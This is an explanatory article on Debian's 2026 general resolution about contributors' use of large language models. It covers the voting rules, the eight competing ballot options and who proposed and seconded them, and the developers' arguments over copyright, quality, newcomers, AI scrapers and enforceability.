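# Debian's 2026 general resolution on LLM usage: the ballot options and the result

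## Debian and how its developers vote on policy

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers build and maintain. In August 2026, its developers voted on whether people may use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text or code, when working on Debian. They chose Option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", from eight proposals. It neither endorses nor prohibits these tools, and it encourages but does not require contributors to disclose AI help. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the official page for the vote, reports 1,045 developers, and Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) reports 425 ballots.

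The operating system consists of the Linux kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and thousands of ready-to-install applications, according to Debian's *Introduction*. All of it is free software, meaning anyone may use, study, change and share the code.

Debian Developers are the project's full members. Debian describes its admission process as strict. Someone who wants the right to upload software should first have maintained packages for at least six months, and an existing member has to vouch for them. Developers vote on matters that concern the whole project, and most of them may upload any package in the archive. Many non-members also contribute by translating, writing documentation, fixing bugs, or maintaining packages that a developer checks and uploads for them. A rule on AI use would apply to these contributors too, although they cannot vote on it.

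### How software reaches Debian's users

Outside projects, such as the Linux kernel, write most of the software in Debian. Developers call these projects "upstream". According to Debian's *Managing Packages*, a package usually consists of the source code as upstream released it and a separate file with Debian's changes. Those changes include build instructions, a changelog, and any patches, which are small edits to upstream's code.

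The package's maintainer, who is responsible for it within Debian, tests the result, signs it with a cryptographic key and uploads it to a part of the archive called unstable. Debian's build machines then compile it for different types of processor. After some days, a script moves the package to testing if it has no new release-critical bugs and doesn't break any other package there. Testing eventually becomes the next stable release, the version meant for general use.

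Archive administrators look at new packages by hand, but the archive software accepts updates to existing ones automatically, without a second person's approval. Debian therefore relies heavily on the maintainer's own judgement. In a March mailing-list debate about AI, Simon (2026) identified this as the key problem. He argued that somebody qualified has to check an LLM's output every time, and that Debian cannot assume everyone who wants to contribute is qualified. He asked for either stricter vetting before people receive upload rights or compulsory review by other developers. He conceded that stricter vetting would make the project harder to join and that compulsory review would use up the time AI had saved.

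Simon also pointed out that Debian can do little about upstream beyond setting a good example, or refusing to package a program and explaining why. The two proposals for a ban therefore dealt only with direct contributions, meaning work that people do for Debian itself. Option 1 lists packaging, documentation and translations by Debian contributors, the project's websites, and "native" software that Debian writes for its own use, such as lintian, which checks packages for mistakes. Option 7's list is longer and includes messages, bug reports and patches that people send to Debian's platforms. Under either proposal, Debian could have kept shipping a kernel that contained AI-written code.

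A packager can describe a task to an LLM tool in ordinary language, have it draft packaging files, a patch or a test, and then check and correct the draft. In July, Benencia (2026) published a log of this sort of work, *Debian contributions*. In one entry, Benencia fixed a bug in foremost, a program that recovers lost files. The program examined the end of each line in its settings file without first checking that the line contained anything, so a blank line made it read the wrong memory. Benencia also added an automatic test in which foremost has to recover an HTML page embedded in other data. In another entry, Benencia supplied the missing help text for a command-line option in pudb, a Python debugger. Somebody had reported the omission in 2014, and the upstream project merged the fix on 12 July.

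A ban on AI in direct contributions would have covered the new test for the foremost package but not the upstream fix to pudb, although the same person did both. Benencia did not mark which changes an LLM had helped with. He wrote that an LLM had helped with most of his recent contributions and that he was responsible for the generated code. He also wrote that packaging suits these tools because it is "mostly mechanical and well defined".

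### The founding documents and the Code of Conduct

Three of Debian's basic texts bore on the dispute, and none of them mentions AI.

Debian's Social Contract (2022), which developers first adopted in 1997, is a list of public promises to users and the free software community. Debian promises to remain entirely free software, to give its own work back to the community, to keep its bug reports open to everyone, and to put the interests of users and free software first. A fifth clause explains how the project deals with programs that some users need but that are not free. No clause restricts which tools volunteers may use, and the text contains no penalties. Option 1 would have added a sixth clause banning direct contributions made with generative AI.

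The Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), part of the same document, set ten criteria for licences. These include that anyone may modify and redistribute the program, that the source code comes with it, and that the terms don't exclude any group of people or field of use. The criteria apply to the terms on which people receive a program, however its author wrote it. LLM output causes a problem only indirectly, because a licence has effect only if the person granting it has the rights to the code, and the law on those rights is unsettled for AI-generated code.

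Debian's Code of Conduct (2014) covers how people treat one another on mailing lists, chat channels and other project forums. They should be respectful, assume good faith and try to be concise. Unlike the Social Contract and the DFSG, the code provides for sanctions. Administrators can ban serious or persistent offenders from Debian's channels, temporarily or permanently. Developers can change the code by an ordinary general resolution. Ian Jackson used this route in Option 3, which would have supplemented the code with rules on AI, including a requirement that people write their messages to other people without LLM help. Violations would have led to disciplinary action.

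### What a general resolution can do

A general resolution is a formal decision made by a vote of all Debian Developers. The rules are in Debian's constitution (current version 1.9, dated 26 March 2022). Developers can use a general resolution to overrule the project leader, whom they elect each year, or the Technical Committee, which settles technical disputes. They can also use one to amend the constitution or, under section 4.1(5), to issue, replace or withdraw non-technical policy documents, including "position statements about issues of the day".

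The majority a proposal needs depends on what it would do. A position statement needs more voters to rank it above "None of the above" than below it. A change to a Foundation Document, a text that Debian regards as critical to its mission, needs at least three times as many voters above as below. The constitution names two Foundation Documents, the Social Contract and the DFSG. The Code of Conduct is not one of them, so Option 3 needed only a simple majority even though it would have created enforceable rules.

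Constitutional amendments also require a 3:1 majority. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) on voting secrecy, Sam Hartman's version of the reform failed in March 2022 even though 149 voters preferred it to "None of the above" and 94 preferred the reverse. Judit Foglszinger's narrower version had 61 voters against it and passed with 185 in favor, two more than it needed.

An older edition of The Debian Handbook describes the founding documents as texts with such wide support that they rarely change, and counts the three-quarters majority needed to change them among the constitution's guarantees. The threshold prevents a narrow or temporary majority from rewriting promises that users rely on. It also lets slightly more than a quarter of the voters who take a side block a change that all the others want.

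The majority a proposal needs depends on which document it would change, not on how strict it is. Option 7 would have barred generative AI output from direct contributions, but it needed only a simple majority because it left the Social Contract unchanged. Matthias Geiger, who wrote Option 1, believed that Debian's existing documents already ruled out LLM contributions. He proposed the new clause "to remove all doubt", but adding it meant that Option 1 needed a 3:1 majority.

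A resolution that passes by simple majority can still bind people, depending on its wording. Under the constitution, individual developers decide about their own work and nobody has to do a task they do not want to do, but they must not actively work against decisions the project has properly made. A simple majority could therefore have adopted anything from a polite request to a prohibition, and can replace it later.

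### From proposal to ballot

Any developer may propose a resolution. To reach the ballot, it needs sponsors (also called seconds), other developers who formally back putting it to a vote. The number required, K, is the smaller of 5 and Q, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers. With 1,045 developers, Q was about 16.2, so each proposal in 2026 needed five sponsors. The project leader and the Technical Committee can propose resolutions without sponsors. Sponsoring a proposal does not commit a developer to voting for it. Russ Allbery, for example, sponsored both Option 4, which accepts AI-assisted work, and Option 7, which forbids AI output in direct contributions.

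The first proposal opens a ballot with two choices, the proposal itself and "None of the above". Other developers can then add rival options on the same terms, and in 2026 they ended up with eight. Only an option's proposer may amend it, provided that none of the developers who seconded it objects within 24 hours. If any developer objects to a small correction that doesn't change the meaning, the proposer has to use the amendment procedure.

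Discussion lasts two to three weeks, although the project leader can move either limit by up to a week. Within those limits, each new option or amendment resets the end of the discussion to one week after the change, so that people have time to read it. The discussion on LLMs was extended and ran for exactly three weeks, from 23 July to 13 August. These rules date from a reform in January 2022. Before that, the original proposer had special control over the timing of the vote and, as Debian's *General Resolution* on changing the process pointed out, could use it to put other options at a disadvantage.

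After the discussion ends, the project secretary has up to seven days to publish the ballot and call the vote. The secretary also decides the order of the options, writes the short summaries that voters see, collects the votes, and rules on disputes about what the constitution means. Kurt Roeckx was the secretary in 2026 and announced the result, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

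Voting normally lasts two weeks. Each voter ranks the options, with 1 for the favourite, and may give several options the same rank or leave some blank. Blank options share last place. For the LLM vote, developers filled in ranks from 1 to 9, signed the ballot and sent it by email. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), an online comparison of the options, let them drag the proposals into order and generated the ballot text. An LLM helped write the comparison, and a notice at the top warned of possible errors. The count compares the options two at a time.

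The ninth choice on that ballot, "None of the above", is the default option. Voters rank the options they find acceptable above it and those they find unacceptable below it, even if some are worse than others. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) ranked Options 2 and 4 highest because they clearly accepted LLM contributions while acknowledging the concerns about AI. He ranked Options 6 and 8 next, then Option 5, which he thought failed to acknowledge the concerns but still found acceptable. Below "None of the above" he ranked Options 7, 1 and 3, which he read as forbidding LLM use in various ways.

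The January 2022 reform replaced the default option, "further discussion", because voters who only wanted to reject a proposal might hesitate to rank a call for more debate above it.

Ballots in general resolutions have been secret since March 2022. Before that, only project leader elections were secret, and in other votes anyone could look up how a named developer had ranked the options. Several developers had said that this made them uncomfortable during a 2021 vote, and supporters of secrecy expected results to reflect developers' views more accurately without names attached. Holger Levsen, who four years later proposed Option 8, argued for keeping votes public. He wrote that secrecy and transparency cannot fully coexist, and called a system that is transparent only to some people undemocratic. Under the rule that passed, the secretary still publishes all the ballots, without names but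 in enough detail for anyone to repeat the count, and developers can confirm that the list includes their own.

Hertzog was glad that the 2026 ballots were secret. He had friends in Debian across the whole range of opinion, and he hesitated twice before making his own ranking public. Only the ballots are secret, since proposals and seconds go to a public mailing list. Anyone can see that Marc Haber proposed Option 5 and which eleven developers seconded it, but not who voted for it, unless the voters choose to say.

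## How eight proposals reached the ballot

Developers had tried to settle some part of the AI question three times before August 2026, in 2024, 2025 and February 2026. None of those attempts reached a ballot.

### The 2024 discussion and the withdrawn resolution of 2025

In May 2024, Tiago Bortoletto Vaz (2024) asked the project, in *A policy on use of AI-generated content in Debian*, to decide how people could use AI-generated content. He feared that it was already harming parts of Debian, or soon would. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, had just adopted a ban for reasons of copyright, quality and ethics. Vaz agreed with those reasons, but he asked for opinions first and did not propose a text. He planned to raise a possible general resolution on the voting list if people moved towards a consensus.

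Russ Allbery (2024) thought an unenforceable rule made poor policy, and Gentoo had admitted that it could not enforce its ban. He could, however, imagine a position statement. On copyright, he expected most of the trouble to come from upstream software, where Debian probably could not even detect AI use. He preferred to wait for credible reports that Debian had no right to redistribute a particular program, and then to treat the case like any other breach of the DFSG. He doubted that developers would ever agree on the ethics, since some regard all software copyright as a mistake and others believe strongly in an author's right to control how people use a work.

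Allbery's biggest practical worry was that AI tools could produce large amounts of what he called "low-quality garbage". Even so, he saw no need for a new policy, because Debian already had ways to tell people to stop flooding their colleagues with bad work, whatever tool had produced it.

Vaz conceded that the project was far from a consensus. Each team would continue to judge AI-generated material by its own criteria. He had expected a different outcome, and he hoped the debate would resume once people understood the consequences better.

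In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed a general resolution on a different question, whether AI models themselves count as free software. According to the text on Debian's page for the resolution, a model released under a free licence but without its training data and training program does not comply with the DFSG and cannot enter "main", the part of the archive reserved for free software. Zhou left open whether Debian could distribute such a model in the separate non-free section.

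Eight developers seconded the proposal, and discussion began on 21 April. Two weeks later Zhou was surprised to learn that discussion could last three weeks at most, and asked whether a vote then had to follow. A reply on the list (2025) quoted the constitution to show that it did. Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote took place.

Zhou's 2025 resolution would not have restricted anyone's tools. A developer could want a strict test for the models Debian ships and still leave colleagues free to use models at work. Timo Röhling, Matthias Urlichs and Christian Kastner seconded it in 2025 and seconded Option 5 in 2026.

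### The draft of February 2026

On 18 February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum posted a draft resolution to the voting list. In *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, he wrote that recent discussions had shown a need to find out where the project stood. His draft allowed AI-assisted contributions on seven conditions. He based parts of it heavily on the Linux Foundation's guidance on using generative AI in open source development, the Fedora Linux distribution's policy, and the restrictions that the Python charting library Matplotlib places on its contributors.

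Nussbaum had also used AI tools to improve the draft. One of them suggested the seventh condition, which barred contributors from using generative AI tools with confidential project information. He planned to collect comments for a couple of days and then formally submit the text.

Vaz pointed Nussbaum to the 2024 discussion. Nussbaum replied that he did not remember it and linked to an AI-generated summary, warning that he had not checked it.

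Harlan Lieberman-Berg (2026) urged him not to go ahead. He argued that a general resolution is for decisions that are ready to be made, and that both Debian and the wider free software community were still arguing about this one. He expected a vote to be "extremely divisive -- even schismatic". He had strong feelings about AI himself, but he preferred that people keep talking. Another developer (2026) agreed with Lieberman-Berg.

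Jonathan Dowland (2026) thought that waiting was also risky, because Debian would already have built on AI-generated material if it later turned out to be legally or otherwise tainted. He suggested that it might be safer to forbid some uses at once and relax the rule later than to do the reverse. He also did not accept that a vote had to end the discussion, because developers could refine or overturn the result when they knew more. He noted that nobody had yet written a proposal along these lines.

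Lieberman-Berg worried about what a vote would do to relations between developers, while Dowland worried about what would accumulate in the archive without one. Dowland's argument works only if a ban is easy to relax. That depends on the ban's legal form, since removing a clause from the Social Contract is as hard as adding one.

Matthew Vernon (2026) objected to the substance of the draft. He thought it played down the ethics of generative AI, and he wanted Debian to take a clear stand against the technology and encourage other free software projects to do the same. He argued that AI companies' scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk, overload the sites and ignore robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should not access. He also argued that the finished products draw readers away from the same sites. He considered this a particular danger to volunteer communities,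 because some of the people who used to come to learn something had stayed and joined.

He also blamed the companies for environmental damage from new data centres, more expensive computer hardware and large numbers of bogus security reports to free software projects. He suspected that they wanted people to become dependent on their tools before the price went up. Nussbaum's draft, which allowed the tools, listed environmental damage and aggressive scraping among its concerns in one sentence. That sentence appeared unchanged in Option 2 on the August ballot. Vernon seconded only Option 8, which treats climate damage as decisive.

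Developers also disagreed about what to call the technology they were regulating. Gunnar Wolf found "AI" too vague, since Debian already had packages containing machine-learned data for playing chess and editing images, and nobody was proposing to restrict those. Nussbaum (2026) slightly preferred the broad term because it covered the model, the company running it and the program on the developer's own machine. Like Nussbaum, Sean Whitton wanted to agree to disagree about LLMs, but he didn't accept that the specific technology was unimportant. He pointed out that the sceptics object precisely to how companies produce LLMs and what happens when people use them. Aigars Mahinovs (2026) considered even "LLM" out of date, because a product such as Claude combines several models with other software. He suggested looking at the output instead, such as generated code, tests or documentation.

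The ballot did not use one term consistently. Options 1, 3 and 8 have "LLM" in their titles, and Options 2, 4, 5 and 6 have "AI". Option 7 focused on forbidding output.

Nussbaum also raised the possibility of distinguishing between tools by how free they are. He gave Claude Code as the worst case, a proprietary program that connects to a commercial service running a model that outsiders cannot download and that was trained on data acquired by dubious means. His more open example was Mistral's Vibe, an open source coding agent, used with the company's Devstral 2 model, which people with enough computing power can run themselves. He was not sure the distinction would help in a vote, and he knew of no similar policy elsewhere that made it.

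On 26 February, Thorsten Glaser (2026) resubmitted a counter-proposal he had written in May 2025, when Zhou's resolution was under discussion. He had been arguing in a separate thread, "DFSG-new-queue is AI-generated", where someone recommended the voting list as a better venue. Under his text, a work made with a generative model can be at most as free as the model, so code written with the help of a proprietary model could not enter main.

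Glaser based his argument on copyright. He wrote that the exception for text and data mining lets people train a model to discover trends in data. In his view, it does not cover using a model to produce new output, which would need an explicit licence or training material in the public domain. He asked people who wanted to defend AI not to reply, because they had their own proposal.

Ansgar (2026) replied anyway, pointing out that the clause would remove the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM (a toolkit for building compilers) and everything that depends on them. He asked what the plan was. Glaser had mentioned that he had little time for the matter, and Ansgar suggested that if nobody could maintain all this software, the alternative was presumably to shut Debian down.

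The objection was serious because Glaser's rule applied to code from any source, including upstream projects. His text did not reappear in July. He instead seconded Option 1, which exempts upstream software for now.

Debian's list archive (2026) shows 67 messages for February. Four people who later wrote ballot options took part in the discussion: Nussbaum, Marc Haber, Pierre-Elliott Bécue and Holger Levsen. Matthias Geiger, whose proposed ban started the formal process in July, did not. The couple of days Nussbaum had mentioned passed, and in March he set the draft aside without submitting it.

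### From one proposal to eight

Geiger submitted his proposal, "Ban LLM contributions from Debian", on 22 July. Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) reports that he submitted it with Jesse Rhodes, but Debian's official page names Geiger as the sole author. He acknowledged sources including a policy of the code-hosting service Codeberg, a discussion at the desktop project GNOME about its image viewer no longer taking AI contributions, and the Gentoo policy that Vaz had brought up two years earlier.

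Debian lists 23 July as the start of the formal discussion, although Open Source For You (2026) gave the date as 24 July. Lieberman-Berg's advice to wait no longer applied, because the ban had enough seconds to go to a vote unless Geiger withdrew it. Developers who wanted an option other than a ban or "None of the above" had to put it on the ballot themselves.

The eight proposals reached the ballot quickly. Linuxiac's first report described a choice between prohibiting LLM-assisted work and allowing it under rules on accountability and disclosure, the approach Nussbaum had taken in February. There were four proposals by late July, and Linuxiac's *Debian Opens Vote on the Future of AI-Assisted Contributions* reported eight when voting began.

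The table uses the titles from the ballot and the letters from Debian's vote page. The text version of the AI-assisted comparison, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), lists the same titles.

| Option | Letter | Proposer | Title on the ballot | Legal form | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Matthias Geiger | Ban LLM contributions from Debian via Social Contract | New clause in the Social Contract | 8 |
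| 2 | B | Lucas Nussbaum | Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Position statement under section 4.1(5) | 9 |
| 3 | C | Ian Jackson | Reject LLMs as far as practical, update Code of Conduct | Requests, plus a supplement to the codes of conduct | 9 |
| 4 | D | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Project guidelines; cites no constitutional power | 7 |
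| 5 | E | Marc Haber | Responsible Use of Generative AI | Position statement under section 4.1(5) | 11 |
| 6 | F | Tobias Frost | A cautious approach to generative AI | Position statement under section 4.1(5) | 6 |
| 7 | G | Gard Spreemann | Debian is created by humans | Resolution forbidding AI output; cites no constitutional power | 9 |
| 8 | H | Holger Levsen | Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker | Position statement under section 4.1(5) | 17 |

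Of the four position statements, only Options 2 and 5 provide for change without another general resolution, in a sentence allowing the project's position to evolve over time. Options 6 and 8 are worded only as statements of Debian's current position, although the comparison describes all four as open to change without another resolution.

The sentence comes from Nussbaum's February draft. Haber's Option 5 opens with the same paragraph, word for word, and keeps Nussbaum's requirement that a human oversee any automated process and remain accountable for it. The winning text therefore derives partly from a draft that Nussbaum had not submitted, and it competed on the ballot against Nussbaum's revised version.

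Other proposers also borrowed material. Option 8 shares five paragraphs with Option 6 almost word for word, with "LLM" in place of "generative AI", and adds an argument about the climate before and after them. Spreemann acknowledged that Option 1 had influenced the wording of Option 7. He took his approach from the AI policies of the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) and the Rust programming language.

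According to Debian's page, proposers amended Option 2 twice and Option 3 once during the discussion, made a minor change to Option 4 and corrected Option 8. The page records no changes to the other four options, and Option 5 went to the vote with two misspelled words in its sentence on disclosure.

Nussbaum's text had changed in several ways between February and the ballot, and its seven conditions had become six:

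- **Disclosure became broader.** In February, contributors were to disclose AI use when a significant portion of their work came from a tool "without manual modification", so anyone who reworked the output could have stayed silent. The ballot text also covers work that a tool "substantially assisted". It absorbed a separate condition about labelling AI-generated text in mailing lists and bug discussions.
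- **The copyright condition became lighter.** The draft had asked contributors to check that any third-party material in the output was under a compatible licence, and to supply attribution and the licence terms. On the ballot, they only had to verify their right to submit it.
- **The confidentiality rule became narrower.** The draft had ruled out all generative AI tools for non-public information. The final version rules out tools that send data to "untrusted providers". A developer could therefore examine an unpublished security report with a model running on their own computer.

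The discussion period would normally have ended on 6 August, after two weeks, but it was extended to 13 August. Voting opened at midnight UTC on Saturday 15 August and closed at the end of 28 August. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* dates the secretary's corrected ballot to 15 August. The table uses that ballot's numbering and titles. Its title for Option 1 uses Geiger's original word, "Ban", whereas the heading on Debian's vote page reads "No LLM contributions to Debian via Social Contract". Judging by the archive's numbering, the corrected ballot was roughly the 280th message on the voting list that month, compared with 67 messages in all of February.

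### Who seconded what

Debian's page lists 49 developers who seconded proposals, for a total of 76 seconds. Nineteen of them seconded more than one proposal, and six of the eight proposers seconded at least one competing proposal.

Some developers seconded several similar proposals. Antoine Le Gonidec seconded Options 1, 3, 7 and 8, all of which would have banned or discouraged AI use. Geiger seconded Options 3 and 8, and Jackson, who wrote Option 3, seconded Options 1 and 8. Nussbaum seconded Option 5, which was close to his own proposal, but also Option 6, which encourages contributors to avoid generative AI where practical.

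Others seconded texts that contradict each other. Bécue seconded Geiger's ban and then proposed Option 4, which describes a ban as seemingly "counter-productive and unenforceable". Johannes Schauer Marin Rodrigues seconded both of those and Option 7. Andreas Tille seconded Option 2, which allows AI-assisted work, and Option 8, which condemns LLM use for its effect on the climate. Vaz, who had agreed with Gentoo's reasons in 2024, seconded Options 3, 4 and 7. Allbery, who had thought in 2024 that a ban would be unenforceable, still seconded Option 7, along with Options 4 and 6.

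These combinations are reasonable if seconding a proposal means only that voters should have the choice, not that the developer supports it. Seconding a rival proposal also does little harm to a developer's preferred option. Debian voters rank the options, so two similar texts do not split their supporters' votes as they would in an election where each person picks one. A developer who wanted a ban could therefore second a milder text as a fallback, and a developer who opposed a ban could second it so that the vote would settle the matter.

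The number of developers who seconded an option was a poor guide to how it would do in the vote. Levsen's Option 8 had the most seconders, 17, and Frost's Option 6 had the fewest, 6, but 225 voters ranked Option 6 above Option 8 and 155 did the reverse.

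## Options 1 and 7: two proposals to ban AI-generated contributions

Matthias Geiger's Option 1 and Gard Spreemann's Option 7 would both have kept AI-written packaging, documentation and website text out of Debian, and neither covered upstream software. Geiger also wanted contributors to do their Debian work without generative AI, while Spreemann would have let them use it as long as none of its output ended up in Debian.

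### What Option 1 would have banned

According to the text on Debian's vote page, the proposed sixth point of the Social Contract would have ruled out direct contributions "written with the use or assistance of" LLMs or other generative AI tools. Its list of direct contributions runs from packaging to official web resources and ends in "etc.", and a preamble adds official communication from Debian.

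The preamble also exempts upstream projects whose developers use LLMs, AI-related software, and upstream patches and security fixes. Debian could therefore have kept shipping a program for running language models, as long as the maintainer didn't use one to package it.

Only the clause would have entered the Social Contract, and it is less clear than the preamble. Its only mention of upstream projects is that they "may be included at a later date". Geiger most likely meant that Debian could later extend the ban to them, but someone reading the Social Contract without the preamble could think that Debian might later accept such software.

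Geiger argued that people choose Debian for its stability, and that heavy LLM use is part of a "move fast, and break things" attitude that does not suit Debian. He supported this with arguments about copyright, quality, community and ethics.

### Copyright and the exemption for upstream

Geiger wrote that it is unclear whether LLM output qualifies for its own copyright and whether the licences on the training data carry over to it. Debian already refuses human-written work of unclear legal status, and he saw no reason to treat LLM output more leniently.

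The more serious of these two uncertainties is whether the output copies somebody else's code. US law requires a human author, so text a model produced by itself has no copyright there. Debian could still distribute it, but a copyleft licence, which requires people who pass a program on to share its source code, would have no copyright to rely on. If the output reproduced somebody else's code, Debian might be distributing that code without permission.

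Mahinovs (2026), in *Optimistic take on AI*, called Option 1 the worst and most inconsistent proposal on the ballot. He argued that if the legal status of AI output really is unclear, Debian should refuse all software that contains any, fork the Linux kernel from a pre-AI version, and reject fixes for security problems found with AI. He complained that all three strict proposals (Options 1, 3 and 7) accept AI-written code that somebody develops outside Debian, even if the same person packages it the next day.

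His demand about security fixes goes too far, since finding a bug with an LLM does not put the model's text into the program. But he is right on the main point. Geiger wrote that Debian's rules require "absolute clarity" about licensing, and an infringing passage in the kernel would be at least as much of a problem as one in a packaging script.

The best reply is that a rule covering upstream code would be impractical. As Ansgar had pointed out in February, Debian would lose the kernel and much else. Debian can't rewrite all that software, but it can decide what its own contributors submit, and it is reasonable to limit a legal risk in one place even if you can't remove it everywhere. Debian's contributors also grant the licence for their packaging work, so they need to have the rights to it, whereas the licence for upstream code comes from an outside project. GCC's AI policy makes the same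 kind of exception for code imported from other projects.

This reply turns copyright from a strict requirement into one risk among several, so the case for a ban depends more on Geiger's other arguments.

Joey Hess (2026), who left Debian twelve years ago, described a harm specific to using LLMs for packaging. When he joined, the files that control how a package is built were long and full of boilerplate, which maintainers copied from one package to the next. He wrote debhelper, a set of tools that reduced most of these files to a few lines. He thought that if he had had an LLM thirty years ago, he might have let it generate the complicated files and never simplified anything. He fears that LLMs will take away the incentive to reform tedious procedures. His argument gives a reason to treat Debian's own work differently from upstream software, though he was not defending Option 1.

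### Quality, reviewers and newcomers

On quality, Geiger argued that a model only produces likely combinations of its training data and can't know whether they are correct. He considered packaging a particularly bad fit because its conventions have changed so much over the years. He expected an LLM to mix practices from every period of the archive, with these results:

- watch files, which tell Debian's tools where to look for new upstream releases, that do not work
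- overrides, which silence particular warnings from lintian, in places where they make no sense
- imaginary copyright information

His evidence for this was thin. He cited a university news article from November 2023 about chatbot errors, a 2025 study of how a language model works internally, and a press report in which OpenAI's Sam Altman called hallucinations more of a feature than a bug. None of these is a test of packaging. Mahinovs replied that the problems on Geiger's list had not existed in practice for at least a year. He gave no measurements either, but an article from 2023 is weak evidence about the tools people were using in August 2026.

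Geiger conceded that an experienced packager might get limited use out of an LLM, but he thought a newcomer could not, because they would not know how to fix its mistakes. He added that this might not matter if Debian consisted only of experts who never leave. His argument about quality therefore relies on his argument about community.

Debian replaces the developers it loses by reviewing newcomers' work until they can manage without help. Geiger wrote that newcomers who submit LLM output put extra strain on reviewers, which can lead to burnout. These newcomers also don't learn how packaging works, so they can't take over when a reviewer gives up. Better models would not necessarily help them learn, since a newcomer could submit a flawless package without understanding it.

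Jynn Nelson's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) describes a similar loss at the Rust project. According to Nelson, reviewers used to take a polished, well-tested submission as a sign that its author had put in effort, understood the code and might want to join the community. They were reluctant to reject such work and offered its authors mentoring. A polished submission is no longer good evidence of effort, understanding or interest in joining.

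Hertzog, by contrast, thought that LLMs would help part of the next generation learn computing, and even Debian packaging, and that refusing them altogether would make it harder to attract people. He also knew of current contributors who would probably stop if Debian forbade LLMs, although he thought others would leave if Debian accepted them.

Neither Geiger nor Hertzog had figures on what happens to newcomers who use LLMs. The Rust project is trying to find out by labeling submissions that contain LLM-written code and collecting them in a private channel, where members can check whether the contributors are learning and whether they come back.

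### The conduct of AI companies

Geiger objected on ethical grounds that AI companies scrape the whole web for training data and disregard licences and robots.txt. He wrote that for Debian this has amounted to a large and permanent denial-of-service attack, which sends a site so many requests that it can't serve its ordinary visitors. He also objected to the resources companies use for training and those Debian now wastes checking whether visitors are human.

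Several people have documented trouble with Debian's websites. In December 2025, Ian Jackson (2025) found that he had to enable JavaScript and then cookies to look something up on packages.debian.org. Debian's automatic testing service had started to require a login to browse its data. When Boyuan Yang (2025) clicked the login button, the service blocked Yang's home connection, although it was the first visit from that address. Nadzeya Hutsko (2025) learned that a filter against scrapers was blocking people because their browsers reported running on Windows or macOS.

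Kern (2026), in *What is happening with this "connection verification"?*, explained that Debian's web servers ran out of capacity to accept connections. Some services, including the bug tracker, started a new process for every request, and some pages took a lot of computing to produce. The administrators put proxy servers in front of the sites. A visitor without the right cookie now gets a page where the browser has to solve a small JavaScript puzzle. Most scrapers do not run JavaScript, but neither do search engines, so Debian had to add a list of well-behaved crawlers that may skip the puzzle.

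Mahinovs blamed badly configured systems and compared the load from AI scrapers to that from a badly configured Perl script. Kern's account partly supports him, because the services' old design made them easy to overload, and packages.debian.org could cope once it was repaired. But bad configuration does not explain what Steve McIntyre (2026) reported in January. After administrators blocked whole ranges of addresses, downloads started arriving from home connections around the world, spread out so that they were harder to block. McIntyre later seconded Option 7.

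A ban on LLM use in Debian would hardly have reduced the scraping, and Geiger did not say it would. He granted that a single LLM session uses few resources, but objected that it is possible only because of what the companies have done. Jackson (2026) wrote more bluntly that developers who used these tools were getting into bed with the people who kept taking down Salsa, Debian's code-hosting site. These objections support a ban only if it is wrong to benefit from a product whose makers have harmed you, even when refusing it would make no difference to them. Kern, who had explained the overload, seconded Option 2, which allows AI-assisted work.

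### The difficulty of reversing Option 1

Wouter Verhelst (2026), in *Programming and GR 2026 002*, agreed with much of Geiger's ethical argument. He wrote that AI companies disregard licences and the people who run web services, and that their data centres' energy and cooling needs worsen environmental problems. He thought LLMs were, for now, "problematic and to be avoided".

But he did not think these problems were inherent in the technology, and he objected that Option 1 did not account for future models that might not have them. He pointed out that a change to the Social Contract is "especially difficult to reverse (on purpose)". He still thought that if Debian wanted a ban, this was probably the best way to do it.

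The objection is stronger against some of Geiger's arguments than others. Courts could settle the copyright questions, models could become reliable at packaging, and a company could train a model on properly licensed data without overloading anyone's website. Each change would take away a reason for the ban, but the clause would remain until a 3:1 majority voted to remove it. Geiger's worry that newcomers would not learn could still apply after all of these changes. Option 7 would have been as easy to repeal as to adopt. In the vote, 213 voters ranked it above "None of the above" and 192 ranked it below.

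### Whether a ban needs enforcement

Geiger expected people to ask how Debian would enforce the ban, and he admitted that this could be a challenge. He wrote that the ban was a statement of intent and that he trusted the community to follow it in good faith. Spreemann did not discuss enforcement, and *Debian General Resolution* lists no enforcement language for Option 7.

Among the rival proposals, Pierre-Elliott Bécue's Option 4 calls a ban unenforceable, and Holger Levsen's Option 8 cites the difficulty of detecting LLM use as a reason to issue only a position statement. Debian's upload system makes detection harder because the archive accepts a maintainer's update without requiring anyone else to look at it.

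The best answer comes from the Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. They are meant "to remove plausible deniability", so that a contributor has to either follow the rule or break it knowingly. Reviewers do not have to investigate whether contributors used an LLM. The policy says that writing style is not evidence, and that people who write English as a second language are among the most likely to be falsely accused. Nelson adds that a clear rule lets moderators judge what somebody did, and consider intent when they decide how to respond.

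This is a good defence of rules that nobody can fully police. Debian has other such rules, and its developers generally have to take one another's word about who wrote a patch. But the defence is weaker for Option 1 than for Rust's policy. Rust's contributors can use an LLM in many ways if they disclose it, and those who lie about it risk a warning and eventually a ban. Option 1 has no penalties and gives honest users no way to submit AI-assisted work. Someone who had already done the work with an LLM would have a reason to hide it, and those who obeyed the rule would lose the most.

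### Option 7 and the work that falls on others

Spreemann's proposal disallows "the output of generative AI as direct contributions to Debian". Its list of direct contributions includes messages, bug reports and Debian's infrastructure. The proposal describes generative AI as technology whose output is the kind that humans would ordinarily produce and consume. This excludes ordinary compilers, because people do not normally write or read machine code.

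Debian has strict rules about what goes into the distribution but doesn't usually tell people which tools to use. Spreemann wanted to keep it that way, so contributors could still use AI to explore, research, analyse or criticise. Sean Whitton (2026) had made a similar suggestion in February, writing that somebody might want to vote to keep generated code out but allow other uses of LLMs. He seconded Option 7 in the summer.

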